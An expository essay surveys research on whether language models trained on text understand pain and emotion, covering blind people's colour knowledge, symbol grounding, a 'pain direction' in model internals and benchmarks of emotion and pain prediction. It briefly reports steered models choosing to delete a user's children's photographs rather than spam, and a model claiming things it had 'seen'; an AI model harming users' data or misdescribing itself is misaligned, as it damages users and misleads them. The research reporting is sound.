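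Even good evidence for the spacing does not convey how the pains feel. People comparing five bad smells could have produced the same percentages, so the scores cannot contain whatever makes a pain feel different from a smell. The learner could work out from other text which scale was which, since people take painkillers for pain and open a window for a bad smell. It would then know the pain of a kidney stone roughly as Conee's Martha knew cherry red, by its place among other things, but unlike her, it could not take the last step of imagining the experience.

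Pains differ in kind as well as strength, so a single scale cannot represent them all. Multidimensional scaling uses judgements about which pairs of things are most alike to arrange those things as points, with more similar ones closer together. Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, asked people to rank every pair of nine colour names by similarity. The rankings of everyone with any colour vision produced the colour circle that Newton described. When colour-blind people ranked the colours themselves instead of the names, red and green lay much closer together. They had presumably learned from other people that red and green are very different. The rankings of totally blind people all fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision.

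### What people born blind know about colour

In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought a blind man might learn to say that marigolds are yellow and suppose the word described their texture. People born blind are a useful comparison for a text-only learner because none of their other senses detects colour, though those senses give them more to build on than text alone.

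People born blind also know more about sight than Locke expected. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) compared how 25 people born blind and 22 sighted people understood verbs of seeing and light. Both groups knew that staring is intense and prolonged while peeking is brief, and that a flash is stronger than a glow. Words for pain differ in similar ways, as a twinge is shorter than an ache. In *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, blind adults also judged "redder" a more natural word for comparing a red mug with a purple one than with a blue one, though the similarity of the colours affected their answers less than it affected sighted people's.

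*How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan, 2021) describes a 2018 study by Armin Saysani, Michael Corballis and Paul Corballis in which some blind people rated the similarity of colours accurately enough for scaling to produce something like the colour wheel. In a later study, Saysani and the two Corballises asked 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people to rate nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. Some blind participants answered very much as sighted people did, but the blind group agreed less with one another (a correlation of 0.35, against 0.49 for the sighted group).

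To find out whether text could be the source of these associations, van Paridon and colleagues trained word embeddings on fiction and calculated where each colour lay on each scale. For blue on the scale from cold to hot, the calculation was

$$\cos(\text{hot} - \text{cold},\ \text{blue}),$$

which is larger the more closely the numbers for "blue" line up with the direction from cold to hot. These positions predicted the ratings of both groups. A colour that was one standard deviation further along a scale in the text got a rating 0.68 standard deviations higher from sighted people and 0.46 higher from blind people. When van Paridon and Lupyan added 130 more sighted people to the analysis, the figures were closer, at 0.40 and 0.33.

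The researchers removed every sentence that contained both a colour and one of the adjectives, such as those about lips turning blue with cold, but the program's predictions barely changed. The predictions became much worse when they removed sentences containing linking words that 100 students had suggested, such as "ice" for blue and cold or "banana" for yellow and ripe. These sentences made up 31 per cent of the text, but the loss of text can't be the whole explanation, because a different cut of 80 per cent harmed the predictions less. One of the sentences that did most to move "blue" towards "cold" was about cold seaside air and did not mention blue.

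Much of what text reveals about pain is probably indirect in the same way. Few people have written that a kidney stone hurts more than a paper cut, but a learner can infer it because accounts of kidney stones mention ambulances and morphine, and accounts of paper cuts generally don't.

### What blind people get wrong

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) found that text and conversation teach some things about appearance much better than others. Twenty people born blind and 20 sighted people sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The two groups' piles matched closely for shape (a correlation of 0.81) and texture (0.77), but poorly for colour (0.35). The sighted group put white animals together (swans, polar bears and sheep) and pink animals together (flamingos and pigs), but the blind group's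 piles showed no such pattern.

Participants also ranked animals by size. The average order was nearly identical in the blind and sighted groups, although individual blind people departed from it more. Fifteen of the 20 blind people and 19 of the 20 sighted people said elephants are bigger than rhinos, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears above cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a 2025 study of gestures and spoken descriptions, also found that blind and sighted people share a lot of knowledge but differ in the details, especially for animals.

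The poor match on colour is surprising because colour was the easiest feature to put into words. Sighted people labelled their colour piles with one or two words and mostly chose the same ones, whereas their labels for shapes were long and varied. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that they mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, for example that a robin must have feathers and wings because it is a bird. This works well for shape and texture but badly for colour, which varies widely within each kind. It also explains why half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur. Sometimes the inference is more accurate than a quick look. Sharks have scales that are too small to see easily, and more than half of the blind participants said they have scales,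 while most sighted people said they have skin.

A learner with only text can estimate the pain of an unfamiliar injury from injuries of the same kind, but the estimate may be wrong when the injury differs from others of its kind. The learner might expect the deepest burns to hurt most, though they can hurt less than shallower ones because they destroy the nerves. It can know this only if someone has written it down. A language model has processed far more text than any blind person has read or heard, so it is less likely to miss a fact that people do write down.

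Explanations may be more useful than isolated facts. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes work by Kim and others in which only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow. But blind people know that two strawberries are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various man-made objects were likely to have. Both groups gave fairy-tale books more colours than instruction manuals, and one blind participant explained that colours catch a child's attention. An individual blind person's answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for an individual sighted person.

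The same researchers gave the task to a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text. Its answers correlated at 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. When the researchers compared objects of similar shape, such as the two kinds of book, GPT-4's answers about the difference in colours correlated with blind people's (0.60) but not reliably with sighted people's (0.23). This may not be a pure test of learning from text, because *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-4 as a model that also handles images. GPT-4 also explained one of its answers by referring to the instruction manuals "I've seen". A model trained on the writing of people who have seen manuals can produce that phrase without having seen anything.

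### Where models and people rate words differently

Colour is only one kind of sensory knowledge. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words, using two existing collections of human ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. People had rated, among other things, how emotional a word is, how strongly they experience what it stands for through each sense, and how much they use body parts such as the hands or mouth when dealing with it.

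Models agreed with people most on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less on sensory features, and least on features of movement. Models that had also learned from images agreed more closely with people on visual features. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, concludes that a learner can learn about some domains, including emotion, from language alone, but that its sensory and motor knowledge will be poor.

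A model with this gap could still be good at judging pain, because rating how strongly people feel toothache inside the body is a different task from rating how much it hurts. A model could do the first badly and still correctly rank toothache as more painful than a stubbed toe. Models seem to learn about emotion well from text, which suggests that they will represent the unpleasantness of pain better than its sensory side. For the cancer patient who cannot speak, a mistake about unpleasantness would be more serious, but a doctor looking for the cause of a pain needs to know what sort of pain it is.

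*Embodied language of emotions* suggests that text carries some information about the bodily side of feelings. Sighted and blind people linked emotions to parts of the body similarly, with correlations above 0.79 between all the groups. Associations in a simple embedding of Italian text also correlated with people's answers, but only at 0.29 for sighted people and 0.38 for people born blind. All the participants had bodies and emotions, so their agreement may not have come from language.

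The gap in sensory ratings could come from a lack of experience or a lack of data. *Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026), a response to Xu and colleagues, suggests training models further on people's ratings. In earlier work, training on 2,000 human ratings substantially improved a model's estimates of the age at which people learn different words. If a similar amount of training closed the gap for sensory features, including on words the model had not trained on, then the model had lacked information that people could supply. The improvement from images favours a lack of data, since there is no reason to think that training on photographs gave the models any feelings.

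### A pain direction inside language models

Ratings show what a model answers, but researchers can also look for pain in the numbers a model computes along the way. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, did this with 25 models whose inner workings are open to inspection, with between 2 billion and 72 billion adjustable numbers each. They wrote 200 sentences. Half described something painful, which for them included grief, humiliation, acting against one's values and repeated failure as well as bodily pain. The other half described something similar but not painful, such as a threat, anger, bad news or the weight of a blanket. They then calculated

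$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{control}},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average of the model's internal numbers after it has processed the sentences of each type. Finally, they removed from $v$ the main ways in which the control sentences differ from one another. The result is a direction, like the one from cold to hot, and any sentence gets a score for how far along it lies.

In every model, the direction separated sentences describing pain from the others. When one natural-language sentence of each kind was picked at random, the one describing pain scored higher at least 93 per cent of the time. Sentences describing an injury the person could not feel scored lower than those describing pain but higher than the other controls. So the models distinguish damage from pain, though not perfectly. A monitor would need to make the same distinction for a patient with asymbolia. Models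 trained only to predict text did about as well as models with further training, so the distinction seems to come from text.

The separation from fear and sadness is less clear. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.12 between pain and fear and 0.38 between pain and sadness. The figure for fear is low partly because the control sentences included frightening ones, so the calculation subtracted what they have in common with pain. When the researchers measured the pain and fear directions against neutral sentences instead, the similarity was 0.58. The models therefore represent pain and fear as overlapping, as expected of two unpleasant states, but with some consistent difference.

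The researchers also steered the models by adding the direction to their internal numbers as the models wrote. After a neutral prompt, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, steered models wrote about feeling trapped, and with stronger steering they called themselves worthless or a failure. They hardly ever mentioned the body. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that physical pain may be less prominent in the training data, or that representing it is of little use to a system without a body. The way they built the direction probably contributes too. Only one of the five painful categories was physical, and one of the controls was harmless bodily sensation, so the calculation subtracts some of what bodily experiences share. The scarcity of bodily language therefore does not show that the models know little about physical pain.

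When users insulted the model or rejected its work, scores on the pain direction rose. When users described their own suffering, the scores fell, and they were lowest when users had a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone. Scores on the directions for fear and negative emotion rose in response to users' suffering, so the models did detect it, but the pain direction is a poor measure of a model's understanding of what its users feel. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, November 2026), a follow-up, found the same contrast between self and user in some early and middle stages of the models' processing and the opposite contrast in late stages.

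The direction clearly differs from pain in one respect. Animals in pain often seek relief, but when Tagliabue and colleagues gave models a choice between a button described as relieving their pain and a switch connected to nothing, steered models pressed the button less often than unsteered ones. In one model, steering lowered the rate from 86 to 56 per cent. When steered, the same model also chose to delete photographs of a user's children instead of the user's spam 94 per cent of the time, which it never did without steering. The researchers compare the lack of relief-seeking to the passivity of animals that cannot escape pain. A simpler possibility is that steering disrupts the model's choices, since on about half of the prompts the steered model named the harmful button both when asked which was better to press and when asked which was worse.

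### What silence about an internal state shows

If these models were in pain, we might expect them to report it. Ferrara steered three models with the pain direction during neutral tasks, then asked whether anything had changed, offering answers that included pain, sadness, fear and nothing. Because steering also changes what a model writes, its answer might be based on its own gloomy text. To control for this, Ferrara also showed the altered text to the same models without steering and asked the same question.

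The largest model named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials, and the two smaller models almost never named it more often than the text alone would explain. Keeping the direction switched on during the question made little difference at the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used. Yet a simple classifier applied to the models' internal numbers just before they answered distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98 per cent accuracy. After some extra training, the two smaller models correctly reported the added state every time on tasks they had not trained on.

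These results are weak evidence about whether the models feel anything. A person in pain usually knows it, as Dretske argued, so an adult's sincere denial is strong evidence that they are not in pain. In these models, a state can affect behaviour without affecting their reports, so the lack of a report is much weaker evidence. A positive report would also be weak evidence, because the extra training taught the models to match a label to an internal pattern, which they could do whether or not the pattern felt like anything. Tagliabue and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the pain direction involves conscious experience.

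For a patient, it matters more whether the model represents her pain accurately than whether it feels pain, and it might do that without being in any state like pain. Some philosophers, though, think that if the model has never experienced pain, its word "pain" does not refer to pain.

### Whether a model's word "pain" is about pain

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which is the problem of how words are connected to the things or experiences they stand for. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more symbols that need defining. Trott notes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* that a language model trained on text is close to this position, because it represents words by their relations to other words. Harnad proposed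 connecting some basic words to the senses and building the rest from them. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description. A learner that feels nothing has no words connected to feelings from which to build others.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case against language models in 2020. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to reply in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its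 meaning.

The octopus in Bender and Koller's story has read only two people's messages, which may never have mentioned bears. A language model has processed a great deal of advice about bears and can usually repeat or adapt it, so the story is a poor guide to how well a model trained on far more text will perform. They could still say that the advice gets its meaning from the frightened person reading it.

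David Chalmers has argued that thinking does not require senses, since a being that had never sensed anything could still think about mathematics. If so, a lack of senses does not by itself prevent a language model from thinking or understanding. But the argument is weaker for pain than for mathematics, because a being without senses may be unable to think about sensations such as nausea.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a model needs neither a body nor sensors for its internal states to be about things in the world, and that having them would not be enough to make those states about anything. They call this relation reference and argue that it is the important meaning of "grounding" among several. On the kind of theory they favour, a state is about something if it carries information about that thing and developed in a way that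 gave it the function of doing so. A bee's dance can be about nectar because dances that correctly indicated nectar helped hives to survive. When people reward a model for true answers, training can give its internal states a similar function.

On this view, a model's states could be about a patient's nausea if training had shaped them to track what people in her condition feel. The pain direction looks like a poor candidate, since its score falls when a user describes a kidney stone. Harnad might reply that such states track what people say about nausea, and that the feeling itself is missing. But suppose two models give identical forecasts of her nausea under each treatment, and only one has states that are really about nausea. Her doctors would have a reason to prefer that model only if they expected it to forecast better in cases nobody has yet described.

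## How well language models predict emotion and pain

Researchers can check a model's forecasts of how people feel, whatever the model's words refer to. They have compared forecasts with the answer key of a test, the average rating from a group of people, and one particular person's report of what they felt. The last comparison matters most for the cancer patient who cannot speak, because her doctors want to know how she would rate her own nausea. Models and people both do worst on this comparison.

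Newer models have replaced nearly all of those in the published tests and may well score higher. How much higher depends on whether the errors come from misreading what people wrote, which a better model can avoid, or from details people left out, which even a better model can only guess at.

### Tests with an answer key

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) evaluated six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on five tests that psychologists had designed for people. The models, all now out of date, took each test ten times and averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people in the tests' original validation studies.

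In a typical question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The test's designers based the answer key on appraisal theory, which holds that people's emotions depend on how they judge events. The expected answer is presumably relief, because something unwelcome has stopped. The other tests use different kinds of answer key.

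| Test | Task | Basis of the key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion understanding (STEU) | Name the feeling a situation causes | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| Emotion knowledge (GEMOK-Blends) | Name two feelings from a longer story | Typical signs of each emotion, from theory and earlier studies | 85% | 67% |
| Emotion management (STEM) | Choose the best action for someone upset | Experts' judgement | 78% | 52% |
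| Regulating one's own emotions (GECo) | Choose helpful thoughts about a problem at work | A list of helpful and harmful ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
| Managing others' emotions (GECo) | Respond to an upset colleague or client | Theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

The human scores may be a little low, since many participants in the original studies were students. When Schlegel and colleagues gave the tests, two of them in short versions, to 467 British and American adults, the average was 62 per cent, still clearly below the models' scores.

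The models' training data may have included some of the questions, because anyone can download the full lists for three of the tests. But memorization probably doesn't fully explain the results. The models did best on the test of regulating one's own emotions, whose questions researchers can't print because of copyright. ChatGPT-4 also wrote 105 new scenarios, and readers judged that 88 per cent of them were not close to any original. People found the new tests about as hard as the old ones overall, although one was much easier and another much harder.

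Because the characters are invented, a high score shows only that a model can predict what people generally expect others to feel. A real Alfonso might have been counting on that supervisor to sign his visa papers and felt dread. In another question, Rachel is at a concert by her favourite band and feels like singing and dancing. The possible answers include "happiness and pleasure" and "joy and happiness", and a real Rachel might have accepted either. Only one fits the theorists' account of how joy differs from happiness, which a model trained on a great deal of psychology has probably learned. The models also tended to do better on questions that people found easier, with a correlation of 0.46 across all the questions, as one would expect if both were using the same conventions.

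Such conventions help a new nurse guess that a patient waiting for biopsy results is frightened, but they are of little use for understanding a patient who isn't.

### Average ratings of words and pictures

Testing models against ratings from real people avoids relying on a theorist's answer key. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, asked five models to rate words and photographs in the same way that large groups of people already had. GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, did best. For words, its ratings of happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust correlated with people's average ratings at between 0.89 and 0.93. The correlation was 0.90 for how pleasant each word was, but only 0.79 for arousal (how calm or excited something makes people). Results for photographs were similar, with 0.89 for pleasantness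 and 0.81 for arousal in one large collection.

Across all the models and collections, happiness was the easiest to match (0.86 to 0.91) and arousal the hardest (0.59 to 0.81). A study of recorded speech found that human listeners are also bad at judging a speaker's arousal, so the models' difficulty may not be due to their lack of a body.

Ogg and colleagues ran each model twenty times to simulate twenty participants. The models' ratings came close to the human average, but the runs agreed with one another more than people did, for every collection and every scale. An average can hide large differences between people. For example, a photograph of a dog may delight one person and frighten another who was once bitten, and the average of their ratings describes neither person's reaction.

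### Why a good match with averages can mislead

Suppose twelve people rate their pain from 0 to 10: four during a blood test, four after having a tooth out and four with a kidney stone. A model given only the cause of each person's pain predicts the average rating for that cause.

| Cause | Four people's own ratings | Average | Prediction for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 |
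| Tooth extraction | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Kidney stone | 6, 7, 9, 10 | 8 | 8 |

The predictions match the three averages exactly, so their correlation with those averages is 1. For individuals, the mean absolute error is 1.7 points, and the model predicts 5 for both a dental patient in mild pain and one whose pain is 8.

Even the correlation with all twelve people's own ratings looks respectable. For a model that always predicts the correct group average, it is

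$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance between causes}}{\text{variance between causes} + \text{variance within causes}}} = \sqrt{\frac{6}{6 + 3.33}} \approx 0.80.$$

The model's accuracy comes entirely from differences between causes of pain, such as kidney stones hurting more than blood tests. If a dentist tested it only on dental patients, there would be no variance between causes, and the model could not rank the patients. A correlation therefore means little unless we know how varied the cases were, and the same is true of predictions of life satisfaction.

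Knowing how much tooth extractions hurt on average is enough for some decisions, such as how much painkiller a hospital should stock. But a dentist deciding whether to give a particular patient something stronger would have to give the model details about that patient, not just the word "extraction".

### What one person felt

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to submit posts they had written and to select the emotions each post expressed from a list of 27. Six strangers then labelled each of the 729 posts, as did five now outdated models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

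Averaged across the emotions, the models found 50 per cent of those the posts' authors had ticked. Strangers of the same race, sex and age group as the author found 29 per cent, and strangers who differed from the author in at least two of these ways found 24 per cent. But the models' labels were no more reliable than the strangers'. Fewer than four in ten labels from the models or from either group of strangers matched the author's, so the models seem to have found more emotions mainly because they named more. For grief and sadness, the strangers who resembled the author did about as well as the models or better. The authors reported what their posts expressed, which is not always what they felt while writing.

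*Reading between the lines*, by Oded, Rubin and colleagues, tested language models on longer accounts, using transcripts of people telling emotional stories from their own lives. From the words alone, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini judged the speakers' feelings at least as accurately as a comparison group of 127 students.

The most detailed recent test, *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026), included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A thousand people in Britain and the United States described a recent emotional event, rated the strength of their positive and negative feelings, and chose words to describe them. For half of the accounts, five strangers each read the story and tried to guess the writer's answers.

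GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated the strength of negative feelings with errors about a quarter smaller than a typical stranger's, and the strength of positive feelings with errors about a fifth smaller. Some of this advantage may come from caution, since a moderate guess is seldom far wrong, whereas a stranger who has been made redundant may feel sure that the writer was devastated too. The two models also chose words for negative feelings better than strangers did, but they chose words for positive feelings worse when Sun and colleagues scored each account separately. Models in general often missed hope, gratitude and inspiration. A doctor relying on a model that misses hope could underestimate how much a patient wants to continue treatment.

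Sun and colleagues also looked into why the models went wrong. Each writer had rated how much the event mattered, whether they could control it, and who was responsible. When the researchers gave models these ratings, most predicted the strength of the writer's feelings more accurately. When the models had to guess the writer's view of the event first and work from that, most did worse than with the story alone. Their guesses often used exaggerated emotional language.

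So the models could use information about a person's outlook but were poor at guessing it. The strangers, who had felt such things themselves, were not clearly better. In a sample of 100 stories, judges found 57 per cent of Claude's guesses consistent with the writer's own explanation, compared with 45 per cent of the strangers', but they picked a stranger's guess as the best one about as often as Claude's. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from information missing from the stories.

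Models also have trouble predicting where people will differ. In a further experiment, four smaller models had to reproduce the range of views that the five strangers took of each event. Their predictions of which aspects would divide opinion were barely better than chance, and giving them details of the strangers' personalities and backgrounds made little difference.

Observers may learn little about a speaker's feelings from recorded speech. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) used 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, human listeners' ratings agreed with the speakers' at 0.35 for pleasantness and not at all for arousal. The better models also scored about 0.35 for pleasantness and did little better than chance on arousal. In another collection, actors rated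 themselves after watching their own recordings, which made them partly observers, and their ratings agreed much more closely with those of other observers (0.78 for pleasantness and 0.56 for arousal).

Pleasantness was much easier to predict when people spoke about something important to them. One model's agreement with the speakers was 0.8 for the most personal monologues and close to zero for the least personal. The same model had labeled which monologues were personal, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its labels, so the result needs to be replicated. If the result holds, the silent patient's letters about her family would be better evidence of her feelings than her emails about a parking permit.

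*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found agreement of only 0.21 between participants' reports of their own emotions in customer service conversations and outside annotators' labels. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that language models still had difficulty predicting the emotions that people disclosed in their own writing.

The wording of the request also matters. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), models rated a distressing situation as less unpleasant, less unfair and less effortful when asked to consider a person in it than when asked to imagine being that person. A doctor asking about a patient would naturally use the first wording. It would be sensible to try both and check which gives ratings closer to what similar patients report.

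### Pain in patients' own words

Clinicians have felt pain themselves and can usually see the patient, yet they tend to rate patients' pain too low. A 2018 review, *Professionals underestimate patients' pain*, covered 80 studies, with 20,496 patients in total, in which patients and professionals rated the same pain within 24 hours of each other. The review counted a difference only if it was at least a tenth of the scale. Ten of the eleven best studies found that professionals underestimated the pain, and the gap tended to widen as the pain got worse. This fits the earlier finding that people who are comfortable underestimate how pain affects others.

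Amidei, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models to Assess the Chronic Pain*, tested GPT-4, since superseded, on accounts by 43 people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread chronic pain. The patients had written in Spanish about how their pain began, how they managed it and how it had affected their work and families. GPT-4 scored each account from 0 to 10 for severity and for disability, meaning how far the illness disrupted the writer's life. Two pain experts, a psychologist and a physiotherapist, had already scored the accounts on the same scales.

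The researchers measured error by squaring each difference, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives large mistakes extra weight. For comparison, they calculated the error from giving every patient the experts' average score, without using the accounts.

| Error, in points out of 10 | GPT-4 against the experts' average | Same score for everyone | One expert against the other |
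|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1.20 | 1.45 | 1.15 |
| Disability | 1.44 | 1.98 | 1.56 |

GPT-4's assessments differed from the experts' about as much as the experts' differed from each other. But its error in estimating severity was only 17 per cent smaller than that of a method that did not distinguish between patients. All the patients had the same illness and most had high scores, so, as with the dental patients, the diagnosis did not help rank them.

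Much of the error came from scoring everybody too high. The instructions told GPT-4 not to inflate its scores and to look for signs of coping, yet its severity scores were 0.77 points above the experts' on average. This part of the error can be separated from the rest:

$$1.20^2 \approx 0.77^2 + 0.92^2.$$

Subtracting 0.77 from every score would therefore cut the error to about 0.92, compared with 1.45 for the method that ignored the accounts. The remaining error is harder to correct because GPT-4's scores were too similar to one another. It rarely gave a 5 or less and tended not to give a 10. Its scores would be most likely to be wrong for patients at either end of the scale, such as someone who had learned to manage the illness or someone in the worst pain imaginable. A constant error does no harm when doctors only need to know which of two patients is worse off, but it can when they weigh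 pain against some other harm.

GPT-4's scores were higher than the experts', but professionals tend to underrate pain. If these experts did too, GPT-4 could have been closer to the patients' own views. The study doesn't show whether this was so, because it compared the scores with patients' questionnaire answers only by correlation, which doesn't measure whether scores are too high overall. The questionnaire asked how fibromyalgia had affected the patients in the past week. The experts' scores correlated with the answers at 0.41 for severity and 0.44 for disability, and GPT-4's at between 0.36 and 0.49, depending on the settings. Neither set of scores accounted for more than about a quarter of the variation in the answers. Some mismatch is expected, since the accounts covered years and the questionnaire covered seven days.

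Lee, You and Dildine (2026), in *Assessing Pain Catastrophizing Through Free-Text Responses*, found a wider gap between what patients wrote and what they experienced. Catastrophising means dwelling on pain, magnifying its threat and feeling helpless about it. The researchers assigned 91 adults with chronic pain, all taking opioids long term, one of three topics to write about for ten minutes: their worst flare-up, a good day or whatever came to mind. Participants then held a hand in water at 4°C for up to two minutes and answered questions about any catastrophising thoughts they had during the test. Four models, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the texts for catastrophising from 0 to 1.

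The models' scores agreed well with human raters' scores (correlations of 0.73 to 0.86) but much less well with the patients' own reports. Only Gemini's scores were reliably related to what patients reported after the cold water, and the correlation was weak (0.22). Two models' scores also correlated weakly with the patients' general tendency to catastrophise (0.21 and 0.28), and no model's scores were related to pain intensity. All four models' scores correlated more strongly with the patients' anxiety around the time of writing (up to 0.41), so the scores may partly reflect general distress rather than catastrophising.

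However, the study's design made it unlikely that the models' scores would closely match the patients' own. People told to describe their worst flare-up naturally wrote more desperate texts, and the models gave those texts higher scores, but the patients' questionnaire scores hardly differed between the groups. Much of what the models detected was therefore the topic, which the researchers had assigned at random. The questionnaire was also about cold water, which nobody had written about. A reader who understood every word might have done little better, and the study did not test whether the human raters' scores came any closer to the patients' own. The models also gave arbitrary scores to some empty boxes when the researchers first submitted all the texts in one file, so the researchers had to submit each text separately.

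The tone of people's writing can change without a matching change in how they say they feel. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), people practised mindfulness skills with either a specialised chatbot or a general one. The language of those using the specialised chatbot became more positive relative to the other group's, but the two groups' ratings of their own mood did not differ reliably. A hospital that judged a treatment only by the tone of patients' messages could easily mistake an ineffective treatment for an effective one.

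*Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives* (Zhang, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger comparison with patients' own scores, which is now under way. It uses the medical notes of 3,725 American veterans with chronic pain, all of whom rated their pain and its effects on their lives in surveys. A large model will find relevant passages in the notes and help train a smaller one, which will judge whether the pain and its effects are each severe, meaning at least 7 out of 10. The researchers expect results in the first half of 2027. Because the study uses only two levels, severe and not severe, it will not show whether a model can tell a 7 from a 10.

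### Whether models underrate some groups' pain

Clinicians do not treat everyone's pain equally. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites evidence that patients from ethnic minorities in the United States receive less treatment for pain than White patients. In one study, half of a group of White medical students and junior doctors held false beliefs about how Black people's bodies differ from White people's, and those who did gave a Black patient lower pain ratings. In one emergency department, women were less likely than men with similar pain scores to get an opioid (45 against 56 per cent). Models learn partly from what clinicians write, so they could learn the same biases. Earlier researchers found differences in treatment by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are very old models.

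Young and Matthews tested 17 newer language models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, some with several different settings. They used 50 cases written by clinicians and six of their own, and varied only the patient's race and sex. They stated these outright in some versions and implied them with a name in others, in case explicit labels made a model show less bias. They compared each version with the same case about a White man.

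None of the 1,386 comparisons in this test showed a difference after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They could also rule out differences in pain ratings of one point or more out of ten. The results for opioids were less certain. In a smaller study of four models, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The White man received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of responses, depending on the model and its settings. In these cases, the choice of model would affect a patient's treatment far more than the patient's race or sex would.

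Equal ratings can still be inaccurate. A model that gave every patient an 8 would pass this test. The test also used identical descriptions, but clinicians may describe two patients in the same pain differently. Zhang and colleagues note that how clinicians record pain varies with patients' social and demographic background. A model that treats the same words the same way would carry those differences into its ratings. The silent cancer patient is especially vulnerable to this, because her notes contain only what the staff noticed and thought worth writing down. If they underrated her pain, even a model that reads the notes carefully will probably underrate it too.

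## Predicting life satisfaction after illness, disability and loss

Professionals tend to underrate patients' pain, but people usually make the opposite mistake about life with a long-term illness or disability, expecting patients to be less happy than patients say they are. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) cites an early example from 1978, in which people on dialysis rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. A model that learned about illness from text could pick up either estimate, depending on who wrote the text.

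### Life on dialysis

The healthy people may have been too gloomy, or the patients may have been hiding their unhappiness from those who looked after them. To find out, Riis and colleagues recorded people's moods as they happened. They matched 49 dialysis patients with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. Most dialysis patients spend about three hours, three times a week, attached to a machine that cleans their blood, and must follow a strict diet. For a week, each participant carried a handheld computer that beeped at random, usually once every 90 minutes, and asked them to rate their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). In interviews, participants also estimated how they would feel in other circumstances.

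| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Remembered at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The measured difference between the groups was 0.13 and could easily be due to chance. Healthy people rated their own mood in a typical week at 0.67, so they expected dialysis to lower it by about 1.05, eight times the measured difference. Only about a third of the patients the researchers approached took part, but those who declined and filled in a short questionnaire reported a similar average mood (0.74).

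The patients made a similar mistake, estimating that without kidney disease their mood would have averaged 1.16, well above what healthy people reported. Most had presumably been healthy once, so even people who had lived in both conditions compared them inaccurately.

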